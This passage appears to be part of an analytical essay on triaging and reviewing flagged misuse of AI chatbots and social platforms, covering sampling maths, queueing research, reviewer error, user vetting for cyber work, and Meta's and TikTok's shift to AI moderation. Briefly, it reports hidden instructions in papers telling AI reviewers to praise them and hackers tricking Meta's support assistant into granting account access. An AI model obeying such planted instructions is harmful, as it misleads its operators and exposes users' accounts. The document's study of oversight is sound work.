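In October, the first month under the cap, submissions rose to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). This was 4.4% more than in September, but October is a day longer, so the daily average rose by only about 1%. The cap may still have slowed growth, and it may have reduced moderators' work if it mainly removed poor papers from the heaviest submitters. We can't tell from one month's total whether it did either.

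The cap may also hold back productive researchers. Avasthi (2026) objects that it limits how much science enters the record to what volunteer moderators have time to handle, now that AI and laboratory automation can take someone from a question to a result in days. An AI company with paying customers would face a similar complaint, but it could more easily use some of their fees to hire reviewers.

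### Unpredictable sampling

When reviewers can't read every flagged case, the company has to keep adversaries from learning which ones go unread. If it always skipped the same kind of case, an adversary who worked out which kind could send any number of them without risk. Random selection gives every flagged case some chance of review.

If reviewers have a chance *q* of catching each case, and the chances are independent, they catch at least one of *n* cases with probability

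1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

In the flooded queue, the chance of catching any one harmful request, *q*, is 20%. Someone who sends one will probably escape notice, but someone who sends ten has an 89% chance of being caught at least once. If one caught request leads investigators to the person's other accounts, spreading requests across them offers much less protection.

Reviewing flags at random is inefficient when some are clearly more serious than others, so a company might reserve only part of its capacity for it. If reviewers chose 1,000 of the 40,000 flags at random, that sample alone would give them a 2% chance of catching any one case of misuse, but an 87% chance of catching at least one of a hundred cases from the same network.

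## Deciding which cases people should read

Triage rules determine which cases people read, in what order and for how long. Random selection makes it harder for adversaries to predict which cases people will read, but it gives trivial cases the same chance of review as dangerous ones. A company therefore needs a better form of triage for most of its review time.

### Setting two thresholds

Under the fixed thresholds that Lykouris and Weng criticise, people read only the band of scores between automatic passes and automatic blocks. Suppose the hypothetical chatbot's classifier sorts a day's billion messages like this:

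| Score | Misuse | Harmless messages | Share that is misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 3,000 | 1,000 | 75% |
| High | 2,000 | 49,000 | 3.9% |
| Middle | 2,000 | 350,000 | 0.6% |
| Low | 2,000 | 600,000 | 0.3% |
| Lowest | 1,000 | 999 million | 0.0001% |

The overloaded team of 300 reviewers from the earlier example can read 450,000 a day, or 0.045% of the total. If *S*(*x*) is the share of messages that score above *x*, the lower threshold *L* and the upper threshold *U* have to satisfy

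*N* × [*S*(*L*) − *S*(*U*)] ≤ *C*,

where *N* is the number of messages a day and *C* is the number the team can read. Capacity therefore limits how many messages the band can hold, and the company can only choose where to put it.

The high and middle rows together contain 403,000 messages, so the team can read both. The system automatically blocks the highest row, including 1,000 harmless messages, and passes the two lowest rows, including 3,000 cases of misuse. Lowering the upper threshold would block more harmless messages, and raising the lower one would let more misuse through. With only 150 reviewers, the company would have to pass about half of the middle row unread, including about 1,000 more cases of misuse.

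It could instead block the high row automatically, which would free enough time to read 51,000 randomly chosen messages from the low row. These would include about 170 cases of misuse, but the system would block 49,000 more harmless messages every day. That seems a very bad tradeoff for most kinds of misuse.

The team also has time to check all 4,000 automatic blocks, since it can read 47,000 messages beyond those in the two rows it already reads. Reviewers could then reverse the wrongful blocks, but only after the users had been refused. In Lykouris and Weng's model, the AI likewise makes a provisional decision about every post, and a reviewer who reads the post can overturn it.

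Lykouris and Weng also object that a post's average harmfulness is a poor guide to whether a person should read it. Suppose half of the posts of one kind do 1 unit of harm and the other half do 1 unit of good. Their average is zero, so they fall in the middle of the band. Now suppose 90% of the posts of another kind do 2 units of good and 10% do 8 units of harm. Because these are good on average, a system with two thresholds might keep them all without review. But keeping them does an average of 0.8 units of harm per post, compared with 0.5 for the first kind, so a reviewer would prevent more harm by reading the second kind, even though they look safer.

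### Harm prevented per minute

A company also has to decide which cases in the band people read first. One simple rule ranks them by the harm that a minute of review can be expected to prevent:

priority = chance of misuse × harm if it is real ÷ minutes needed.

If a case has a 2% chance of causing 1,000 units of harm and takes ten minutes to review, its expected harm per minute of review is 0.02 × 1,000 ÷ 10 = 2. A case with a 40% chance of causing 10 units of harm that takes one minute to review comes first, because its expected harm per minute is 0.4 × 10 ÷ 1 = 4. In ten minutes, a reviewer could read one case of the first kind and prevent 20 units of harm on average, or read ten of the second kind and prevent 40.

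Facebook has used a similar measure. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a "review value" that can combine a post's predicted views, its severity and the time needed to review it. A chatbot company can't predict views for a private conversation, so its estimates of harm are likely to be rougher. The company should also count only the harm that a decision can still prevent.

The ranking can easily depend on a guess. If the harm in the ten-minute case were 2,500 instead of 1,000, its priority would be 5 and it would come first, but nobody can estimate the harm of a possible attack precisely enough to tell those two figures apart.

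### When serious cases never reach the front

Suppose ten reviewers have a total of 4,800 minutes each day, and each day brings 5,000 cases that take one minute to read and 20 potentially catastrophic cases that take ten. The reviewers spend all their time on the one-minute cases and never read the others. After 100 days, 2,000 potentially catastrophic cases have gone unread, about 40 of which were real.

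If its estimates are correct, the rule is right to leave the 20 cases unread. Reading them all would take 200 minutes a day and prevent 400 units of harm, while reviewers could prevent 800 units by reading 200 quick cases in the same time. But a company may reasonably decide that preventing a mass killing matters more than preventing any number of small frauds. It also can't check the 2% estimate unless someone reads the cases.

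A reserved queue for serious cases solves this. If one of the ten reviewers specialises in them, that person has 480 minutes for 200 minutes of work, so serious cases seldom wait long. The specialist can review other cases whenever the queue is empty, so the arrangement takes only about 4% of the team's time away from the quick cases.

Makhijani and colleagues discuss the same danger at Facebook, where reviewers can neglect a queue if they are also qualified to work on a more important one. They compared a strict ranking with fixed shares of reviewers' time for three groups of queues, A, B and C. Most of the valuable cases were in A and C, but the strict ranking put B ahead of C. The strict ranking achieved more when reviewers were scarce, because they spent most of their time on A. With more reviewers, it was better to give 60% of requests for work to A and C together and 40% to B. They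 withheld the actual figures to protect company data, so the paper shows only the direction of these effects.

Facebook also simulated a priority score that increases as a case waits. Giving more weight to waiting time reduced missed deadlines but slowed review of the posts most likely to need escalation.

### Learning from a congested queue

The priority formula requires an estimate of how likely each case is to involve misuse. Companies base this estimate partly on reviewers' past verdicts, so the triage rules that select cases for review also determine what the classifier can learn.

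Lykouris and Weng's paper, now titled *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems*, deals with both problems together. It starts with a system that already knows how harmful each kind of post tends to be. The system sends a new post to reviewers if

*β* × *r* × *ℓ* ≥ *Q*.

Here *r* is the expected loss per period if nobody checks the AI's decision, *ℓ* is the post's lifetime (the number of periods during which people view it), and *Q* is the number of posts of the same kind already waiting. The constant *β* is 1/√(*Kℓ*ₘₐₓ), where *K* is the number of kinds and *ℓ*ₘₐₓ is the longest lifetime. With four kinds of post that all last 2,500 periods, *β* is 1/100. The system then admits a post with *r* = 0.4 if no more than 10 of its kind are waiting, and one with *r* = 0.08 if no more than 2 are. When a reviewer becomes free, the system multiplies each queue's length by how fast people can review its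 posts, and takes the oldest post from the queue with the highest result.

Lykouris and Weng measure how much more is lost under each approach than under an idealised schedule with the same number of reviewers. If the AI decides everything alone, or sends everything to people, this extra loss can grow in proportion to the posts' lifetime. Under their rule it grows at most with the square root of that lifetime, so if posts last 100 times as long, the limit on the extra loss rises only about tenfold. They prove that no fixed, non-random rule can improve on the square root in every case. In a simulation where the number of reviewers alternated between nine and two, the extra loss stayed close to zero.

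A real system has to learn the values of *r*. One standard approach, called optimism, is to assume that reviewing a little-known kind of post is as valuable as the evidence so far allows. Lykouris and Weng show that this can fail badly at its purpose, which is to attract reviews to unfamiliar posts. In one simulation, half of the posts of a long-lasting kind were harmful, and their queue was always the longest, so reviewers read none of the roughly 38,000 posts of a second kind. Of those, 95% were harmful, but the system kept leaving them up because it had no verdicts on them.

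Their solution resembles the reserved queue for serious cases. When it is unclear whether a kind of post is harmful on average, the system puts one example in a separate queue that reviewers check first. This queue holds at most one post at a time, so learning takes up little of the reviewers' capacity. A chatbot company could do the same with an unfamiliar kind of request, instead of waiting for one to score high enough for review.

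*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model answers questions and can pass doubtful ones to human experts. The system accepts the model's answer unless the expected loss from an error is greater than the loss from review, including the delay to other questions. The threshold for review therefore rises as the queue grows. Suppose an error counts as a loss of 10 and the model is right 90% of the time, so accepting its answer has an expected loss of 1. If a review counts as 0.4 and the delays it causes as 0.3, the total is 0.7, and the system sends the question to an expert. If a longer queue raises the loss from delays to 0.8, the total is 1.2, and the system accepts the answer.

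The system estimates the model's accuracy only from the questions that experts answer. If the model happened to do well at first, the estimate might be too high, and the system might stop sending questions to experts and never correct it. Saketos and colleagues therefore use a deliberately low estimate until experts have given enough verdicts. In tests on medical questions, taking account of the queue helped only when experts couldn't keep up.

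### Sorting cases with an unreliable classifier

In *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System*, Lee, Namkoong and Zeng (2024) take the classifier as given and study how to use its labels when some are wrong. In their model, the system assigns posts to reviewers at random and then chooses the order in which each reviewer reads them. They assume that each extra hour a post waits does more damage than the hour before, as it might when a harmful post is spreading.

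A naive system treats every label as correct. It sends reviewers to the queue where another minute of waiting would do the most harm, adjusted for how quickly people can review that queue's posts. Lee and colleagues replace the harm assumed for each label with the average harm across the posts that actually receive it, using proportions from the classifier's confusion matrix, a table of how often it gives each label to each true kind of post.

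For example, suppose another minute's delay costs 10 times the current waiting time for a real threat and 1 times for a harmless post, and both take equally long to review. Of the posts labelled as threats, 30% are real, as are 5% of those labelled harmless. The oldest post has waited 10 minutes in the threat queue and 30 minutes in the harmless one:

| | Labelled as a threat | Labelled harmless |
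|---|---|---|
| Naive cost of another minute | 10 × 10 = 100 | 1 × 30 = 30 |
| Average cost per minute waited | 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.7 | 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.45 |
| Corrected cost of another minute | 3.7 × 10 = 37 | 1.45 × 30 = 43.5 |

The naive system picks the post thought to be a threat, while the corrected one picks the post thought to be harmless, because that post has waited three times as long and might be a threat after all. Since priority rises with waiting time, this rule also makes a queue less likely to be forgotten.

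Lee and colleagues prove that, as utilisation approaches 100%, no other way of scheduling with the same classifier has a lower total cost of delay than the rule. They also simulated moderation with real online comments, sorted by whether each comment was toxic and which of five groups it mentioned. The rule clearly outperformed the best of 672 versions of a system that learned to schedule by trial and error.

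Lee and colleagues also argue against choosing a classifier by its accuracy alone. Of the three they trained, the one with the highest average accuracy, 88%, was right only 55% of the time on its worst category. The other two averaged 84% but were right 67% and 68% of the time on their worst categories. A company should also consider which mistakes a classifier makes, because a threat labelled as harmless may wait much longer for review than a harmless post labelled as a threat.

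Makhijani and colleagues had rejected this family of rules for Facebook three years earlier. They objected that the numbers of incoming posts and reviewers kept changing, that there weren't always enough reviewers, and that nobody knew how severe a post was until someone had read it. Facebook instead built QUEST, a simulator that replayed past cases with reviewers' real schedules and skills so managers could test a change before making it. In one example, moving a queue to another office raised utilisation from 96.4% to 99.6% and the average time to a decision from 189 to 1,343 seconds.

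Lee and colleagues reply that conditions are fairly stable over the minutes or hours in which moderators decide on most posts. That is plausible on an ordinary day, but they acknowledge that breaking news or a coordinated flood of posts could invalidate their estimates. A company could use their rule for daily scheduling and a simulator to prepare for surges.

### What if reviewers make mistakes?

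All four papers treat human verdicts as correct. In Lykouris and Weng's model, a reviewer sees exactly how harmful a post is. Lee and colleagues assume that human review reveals the correct category, and Saketos and colleagues assume that experts always answer correctly. QUEST replays past decisions and treats them as correct.

This could skew a system that learns from its reviewers' decisions. In the earlier example, reviewers who caught 80% of misuse and wrongly reported 5% of harmless messages would report 57,200 of the day's 1,009,000 flagged messages, and 50,000 of those reports would be wrong. An algorithm that treated every report as correct would estimate that 5.7% of flagged messages were misuse, when the true figure was 0.9%. It might then send even more harmless messages of the same kind for review.

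Priority scores can also favor rushed reading. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of real cases among those that normally take ten minutes to read, but only 60% when reading them in five. Multiplying the score by the hit rate gives 0.02 × 1,000 × 0.8 ÷ 10 = 1.6 for the careful reading and 0.02 × 1,000 × 0.6 ÷ 5 = 2.4 for the quick one. With enough cases waiting, quick reading would catch more misuse overall. But the score doesn't include false alarms, which would probably increase too, and a company may not want to miss 40% of planned attacks to read more files. It would have to set a separate minimum reading time for such cases.

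Lykouris and Weng list imperfect reviewers as a problem for future work. Until someone solves it, the proven advantages of these rules are limited to delay and the choice of cases, and a company has to measure its reviewers' accuracy itself.

### Auditing what nobody reads

Appeals reveal almost no missed misuse, so a company that wants to know how much misuse falls below the lower threshold has to read a random sample of the messages it lets through.

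If a share *p* of these messages is misuse, the probability that a random sample of *n* contains none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest share of misuse that is consistent, at 95% confidence, with finding no misuse in the sample. That share is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

A clean sample of 3,000 messages therefore puts the upper limit on the misuse rate at about 1 in 1,000, which still allows a million cases in a billion messages. To lower the limit to 1 in 100,000, or 10,000 cases in a billion, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 messages and find no misuse. This would take 200 shifts at 1,500 messages a shift, or more than 3,000 shifts at five minutes a message.

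Auditors' mistakes weaken the result further. If they recognise only 60% of misuse and find none in a sample of 3,000, that limits the misuse rate to 1 in 600. They may well do worse, since misuse is even rarer here than in the flagged queue. Seeded test items would help to measure how much of it they catch. If auditors also wrongly report 5% of harmless messages, the sample would produce about 150 false findings, and more careful reviewers would have to check each one.

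A company can learn more from the same effort by sampling messages with some scores more heavily than others. In the table above, a random 3,000 messages from the low row would contain about 10 cases of misuse. Finding 10 would suggest that the whole row contained between about 1,000 and 3,700 cases, which is precise enough to help decide whether the threshold is too high. A random 3,000 messages from the lowest row would almost certainly contain none.

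But misuse that the classifier fails to recognise at all is in the lowest row, so the company can't skip that row. It could use most of the audit on messages just below the threshold and the rest on a random sample of everything else, and weight each finding by the number of messages it represents. Makhijani and colleagues used QUEST to weigh a similar trade-off between the reviewing time needed to check the classifiers and the violations the system misclassifies.

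Audits also intrude on people's privacy. The 300,000 messages in a large sample would come almost entirely from users nobody suspects, and an auditor who needs context has to read more of each conversation. A company could show auditors a short excerpt without the user's name and let them open the rest only if something looks wrong, but they would then miss misuse that is visible only in context.

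### Reviewing accounts instead of messages

Besides grouping an account's existing flags, a company can apply a reviewer's decision to later ones. A reviewer who has established that an account belongs to a crime novelist can tell the system not to send reviewers similar scenes from that account for a month.

Scoring an account is harder than scoring a message because the messages may not be independent. If 20 messages each had an independent 2% chance of being misuse, the chance that at least one was misuse would be 33%. But if a novelist's messages all trigger the classifier for the same innocent reason, 20 flags are hardly more worrying than one. Flags of different kinds, such as questions about a weapon followed by questions about a particular person, deserve more weight.

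Clearing an account also creates a risk, because its owner may later misuse it, sell it or lose it to a thief. A clearance should therefore cover only the activity the reviewer examined, expire, and end early if use of the account changes sharply.

### Vetting users for sensitive work

Vetting legitimate heavy users once can spare reviewers many flags. Suppose 1,000 security testers each cause 50 flags a day. If a reviewer reads 1,500 flags in an eight-hour shift, reading them all takes about 33 shifts every day. Spending an hour vetting each tester takes 125 shifts in total, and reviewers recover that time within four days if approval removes nearly all of those flags.

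Anthropic and OpenAI both vet users for cybersecurity work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* loosens the safeguards on its most capable models for approved users at three levels:

| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised attacks on an organisation's systems | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
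| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Anthropic requires more evidence as the risk increases. Individuals show a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. To get Red Team access, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs at least two certified testers, a business registration at least a year old and proof of recent work. For the Specialized level, Anthropic and the US government examine every organisation together. According to an earlier version of the page, Anthropic also considers whether a government could compel an organisation to hand over its access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

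Vetting also has a queue. In October 2026, Anthropic aimed to answer all applications within seven business days. By early December, Red Team reviews were taking longer than their two-week target because of high demand. While applicants wait, Anthropic gives them any lower level of access they qualify for, so the delay affects them less. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, so weak applications may return to the queue.

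Some organisations entered earlier through Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 participants access to Claude Mythos Preview to test their defences and added 150 more in June 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Anthropic is moving existing members to the Specialized level without requiring new approval for current models.

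OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot that started in February 2026. By April, OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), which described a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who uses them. Since June, individuals who use the most permissive models have had to turn on stronger account security, which makes approved accounts harder to steal.

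OpenAI is more selective with its most dangerous model. It released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November 2026 to selected members of Daybreak Red, one of its programmes for approved customers, and plans to extend it to the rest, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). In OpenAI's tests, the model turned 948 known Linux vulnerabilities into working attacks, so wrongly approving a single customer could do a great deal of damage.

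Both programmes have an advantage over OpenAI's old reviews of GPT-3 applications, in which the reviewer saw only a form and a short video. Applicants now have to prove who they are, and Anthropic normally requires them to let it retain data so that it can keep looking for misuse after approval. Anthropic generally doesn't offer its programme through Amazon's Bedrock service, because people can't yet review automated flags there. Organisations that Anthropic has exempted from data retention can join without leaving conversations for a reviewer to read, so the initial vetting matters much more for them.

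Time targets and seat limits don't measure how accurate the vetting is. Suppose 1,000 organisations apply, 10 of them intend misuse, and reviewers detect eight. The other two get looser safeguards than ordinary users, and at the Red Team level each can extend them to as many as 75 people. To measure how often reviewers miss such applicants, a company could submit invented applications with forged evidence and count how many are approved.

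Approval for cybersecurity work doesn't loosen Anthropic's safeguards for biology. A company could vet biologists in a similar way, by confirming their employer, their laboratory's safety approvals and the purpose of a project. But reviewers can confirm that a scientist's credentials are real and still be unsure what the work is for, as with the scientists Anthropic investigated. They would therefore have to approve particular projects as well as people, and review a project again when it changed.

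## Machine verdicts beside or in place of human ones

Alongside the case itself, a reviewer's screen may show a classifier's score, an AI's summary of the conversation or a recommended action such as a ban. Reviewers who see a score form an expectation before they start reading, and a summary influences which parts of the conversation they read. A recommended action can make one decision quicker than the others, much as the Indian moderator's software made removing a post quicker than de-ranking it.

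Companies have good reason to give reviewers AI summaries, since no reviewer has 30 hours to read an 1,800-page chat history and an AI could summarise it in minutes. But a reviewer who reads only the summary can't tell if it leaves out the one message that matters.

### Accepting wrong verdicts

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's verdict without checking it enough. In a 1999 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students monitored instruments in a flight simulation with or without an automated aid. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to point out, while students without it missed 3% of the same events, which were plainly visible on the gauges.

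People also follow advice that is wrong. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms after seeing a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong:

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Least | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
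| Most | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time. Content moderators may be more vulnerable if high turnover leaves many of them inexperienced.

The evidence from people who judge text is weaker. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites an estimate that AI helped write at least 15.8% of the peer reviews for a 2024 machine learning conference. Those reviews were slightly more lenient than others of the same papers. Papers that received an AI-assisted review had an acceptance rate 3.1 percentage points higher than similar papers without one, or 4.9 points higher if they were borderline. The researchers inferred which reviews involved AI, and reviewers who choose to use it may be more lenient anyway.

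A company could ask reviewers for their own verdict before showing them the machine's. This keeps the two verdicts independent but saves no reading time. The company could also show reviewers evidence instead of a verdict. The system in *ComplLLM* (2026) looks for signals that complement an existing decision and shows a short excerpt with a one-sentence explanation, for example that a reply promotes violence. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes using a language model to point reviewers to the relevant clause of a long rulebook. That might help reviewers who can't remember all the rules, but a fluent explanation could also make a wrong verdict more convincing.

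### Ignoring alerts after too many false ones

People can also stop paying attention to a machine that is often wrong, which is known as alert fatigue. Hospital software warns doctors about dangerous doses and drug combinations, and a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of these alerts. Akhawe and Felt reported in 2013 that computer users clicked past 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but only 33% of Firefox's, so the rate may depend heavily on how a warning looks and how many clicks it takes to dismiss.

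A high override rate can be appropriate. In the hypothetical queue where 0.9% of flagged messages are misuse, a perfect reviewer would override 99.1% of the flags. A reviewer who overrode only 96% would act on more than four times as many messages as there were real cases. An override rate doesn't measure whether the reviewer still notices the few correct flags, which is what matters.

Whether reviewers trust a classifier too much or too little probably depends on its precision. Reviewers who dismiss 99 flags for every real case may learn to dismiss flags by habit. In a queue like fal's, where most flags are real, it is easier to fall into the habit of confirming them. A company that improves its classifier may therefore reduce alert fatigue but increase automation bias, so it should measure again how often reviewers wrongly dismiss flags and how often they wrongly confirm them.

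### Whether people and AI do better together

In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, a person and an AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came mainly in tasks where people had to make a decision. Pairs tended to gain when the person was better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%.

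Some arithmetic shows why this happens. Suppose an AI judges 900 of 1,000 cases correctly and a reviewer judges 800 correctly, and they make their mistakes independently:

| | Reviewer right | Reviewer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 720 | 180 |
| AI wrong | 80 | 20 |

The reviewer and the AI disagree on 260 cases, and one of them is right in each. A reviewer who always knew which one to believe would get 980 cases right. One who settled disagreements by tossing a coin would get 850, fewer than the 900 the AI gets alone. To beat the AI, the reviewer has to settle more than 180 of the 260 disagreements (about 69%) correctly. This is demanding, since the reviewer's first opinion was right in only 80 of them.

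Most of the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues collected involved short tasks and older AI systems. Trained reviewers might learn when to distrust a particular classifier, especially if they can look up facts it isn't given, such as an account's earlier activity. But a company can't assume that adding a person to a good automated system makes it more accurate.

### AI and human reviewers on the same cases

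Comparisons from 2025 and 2026 suggest that AI reviewers have come close to ordinary human reviewers on routine judgements. Several of these comparisons use the F1 score, which combines precision and hit rate and is high only when both are high.

*AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) compared AI models with professional reviewers on brand safety, which means deciding whether advertisers would mind appearing beside a video. The reviewers had higher F1 scores than every model in every category. Gemini 2.0 Flash came close to them in the share of death, injury and war videos it found, with 95% to their 96%. That model is now several generations old, so current models would probably do better.

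*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) compared AI models with one trained professional reviewer in two policy areas. The best single models were modestly worse than the reviewer. A majority vote of three models came within 1.8 F1 points of the reviewer in one area and 0.6 in the other. Three human reviewers voting together scored 3.4 and 2.7 points higher than one, which put them about five and three points ahead of the three models.

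These scores depend on whose judgments count as correct. In that study, subject experts settled the correct answers, so ordinary reviewers could be scored as wrong. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) instead treated the labels from the social network Bluesky's moderation service as correct. By that standard, AI models were 84% to 91% accurate at recognising rude posts. Pairs of human moderators agreed 83% to 92% of the time, so the models differed from Bluesky's moderators about as much as the human moderators differed among themselves.

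Bluesky's labels are not a perfect standard, however. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two authors labelled Bluesky posts independently and a third settled their disagreements. They judged that 16.3% of the posts Bluesky had moderated were safe and that 2.7% of randomly chosen posts were unsafe. Their labels are also human opinions and could be wrong in some cases. Their agreement was high but not perfect, with a kappa of 0.81. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) has a similar limitation, because it found weaknesses in AI moderators by testing them against human labels from ten earlier datasets.

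If human labellers get 5% of an answer key wrong, an AI that is always right scores 95%, while a person who makes the same mistakes as the labellers scores 100%. Human labels can therefore hide when machines become better than people. They can also inflate the score of an AI that has learned the labellers' mistakes from their past decisions.

AI review is much cheaper than human review. Suppose a human reviewer costs a company $150 a shift and an AI costs one cent per case. Having people review the hypothetical service's 1,009,000 daily flags would cost about $101,000 a day at 1,500 cases a shift, or $1.6 million at five minutes a case. The AI would cost about $10,000 a day, and a vote of three models about $30,000. A company could afford to have an AI read the whole conversation every time, which it could rarely afford with people.

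Another apparent advantage of machine review is that it covers more languages. Meta (2026) announced that its newer AI systems for Facebook and Instagram work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. TikTok, by contrast, had six human moderators for Estonian. But Meta didn't publish accuracy figures for each language, and a system can work in a language and still judge posts in it badly.

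Adversaries may find an AI reviewer easier to exploit than a human one. In 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers with hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to praise them, and someone could write a similar instruction into a chatbot conversation. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that hackers tricked Meta's AI support assistant into giving them access to about 20,000 Instagram accounts. The assistant made decisions about accounts, though it wasn't a moderator. People are easy to deceive too, as the contractor at Uber was, but a trick that works on one reviewer may fail on the next, while one that works on a model can keep working until the company discovers it.

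### Meta's change to AI review

Meta is replacing human reviewers with AI on a larger scale than any experiment could. In March 2026 it announced that it would rely less on outside contractors and use more advanced AI wherever the AI consistently did better than existing methods. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the companies that had supplied moderators to Meta.

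By June, large language models were handling about half of the review requests at Meta that used to go to people, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. Meta planned to raise the share to 90% for certain types of content by the end of the year. That figure refers to review tasks, so Hutchinson's headline about replacing 90% of staff overstates the plan. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* adds that the change should save billions of dollars a year, though Meta denies that this is the reason for it.

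Meta's case for AI review rests on its own tests. In the early results, one system caught twice as many cases of adult sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and another stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught. AI can also combine clues that mean little separately, such as a login from a new place followed by a changed password. By November Meta's claim was more modest. In a statement quoted in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026), the company says that its AI systems on average make 13% fewer mistakes than humans and find 10% more violations. The early results probably came from tasks that suited AI especially well.

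Employees described the change very differently to the Guardian that month. They said the AI systems missed nuance, especially in languages other than English, and removed legitimate posts. They also said it had become harder to get mistakes corrected. One described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff, according to the Guardian passage quoted in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026). Another had tried to contact teams about a problem and found they no longer existed. Insiders had already told the Financial Times that the rollout was too fast and that Meta lacked adequate measures of how well the AI performed, which Meta disputes.

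Both accounts could be true. Suppose people and AI each decide the same 2,000 cases, of which 200 are hard:

| | Mistakes on 1,800 easy cases | Mistakes on 200 hard cases | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| AI | 27 | 60 | 87 |

Meta has not published its results by difficulty or language. To take an invented example, the AI could make 13% fewer mistakes overall but 50% more on the hard cases, which are the ones employees would hear about. Meta also hasn't given the human error rate, so outsiders can't tell how many mistakes 13% represents.

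Meta explains part of its method in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), where it reports comparing the AI's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. Their decisions are a better standard than those of ordinary contractors, but Meta still chooses both the reviewers and the cases.

Meta's published accuracy figures don't settle the matter either. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives precision of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026. In the third quarter of 2025, the figures were more than 90% and more than 87%, according to Social Media Today. Removals on Instagram seem to have become more accurate while Meta was introducing more AI, but the figures combine human and automated decisions, and precision can also rise when a company removes only the clearest violations. Meta also said that it wrongly removed less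 than 0.1% of all content in the third quarter of 2025, which could still be a large number of posts, since 0.1% of 100 billion is 100 million.

These figures also depend on labels assigned by people. Meta's *Precision* (2025) acknowledges that the staff who label its samples sometimes make mistakes, and says that two people may check a sample, with a third to break ties. Changes in how people label samples can also change the results. The measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes this apparent increase to better reviewer training and workflow changes.

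In the same document, Meta announced that its next reports would use AI to help measure prevalence. The next report showed less nudity on Facebook, which Meta credited to language models that had closed gaps in enforcement. Meta may well be right, but if similar models help both to remove violations and to count what remains, they may miss the same posts both times, and measured prevalence would fall without any real improvement.

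Outside counts are also hard to interpret. Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 210 takedowns of accounts on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). That is about six times the earlier monthly rate. The increase might come from AI, from contentious elections or from more people knowing where to report a takedown, and the count doesn't show how many of the accounts had broken the rules.

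### TikTok's cuts and the moderators' case

TikTok made a similar change in London, announcing in August 2025 that it would lay off hundreds of moderators there (Elton, 2026, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*). The TUC, the federation of British trade unions, told MPs that the more than 400 planned redundancies were all in the team responsible for users' safety (TUC, 2025).

TikTok told a parliamentary committee that AI, outside contractors and specialist teams would make moderation faster and more effective, and that, based on its own analysis, it expected a "positive impact on user safety". It didn't share the data or the risk assessment, according to Nation.Cymru's *TikTok fails to ease MPs’ concerns over AI moderation* (2025). The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, said the company had "come up empty".

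In March 2026, TikTok's Alistair Law told MPs that the company had removed 99.3% of violating content before any user reported it and about 90% before anyone viewed it (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Follow-up on Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms inquiry*, 2026). Both figures cover only the content TikTok removed, so they measure how quickly it acted. They would be 100% if TikTok deleted every new video immediately, and they don't measure how many violations it missed or how many harmless videos it took down.

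Elton reports that TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them automatically. The remaining 3% would be about 5.6 million videos, or some 60,000 a day. Lynda Ouazar, who moderated for TikTok for three years, told Elton that human moderators protect the public from what the algorithms miss. If she is right, the small share that people handle includes many of the cases that the machines can't.

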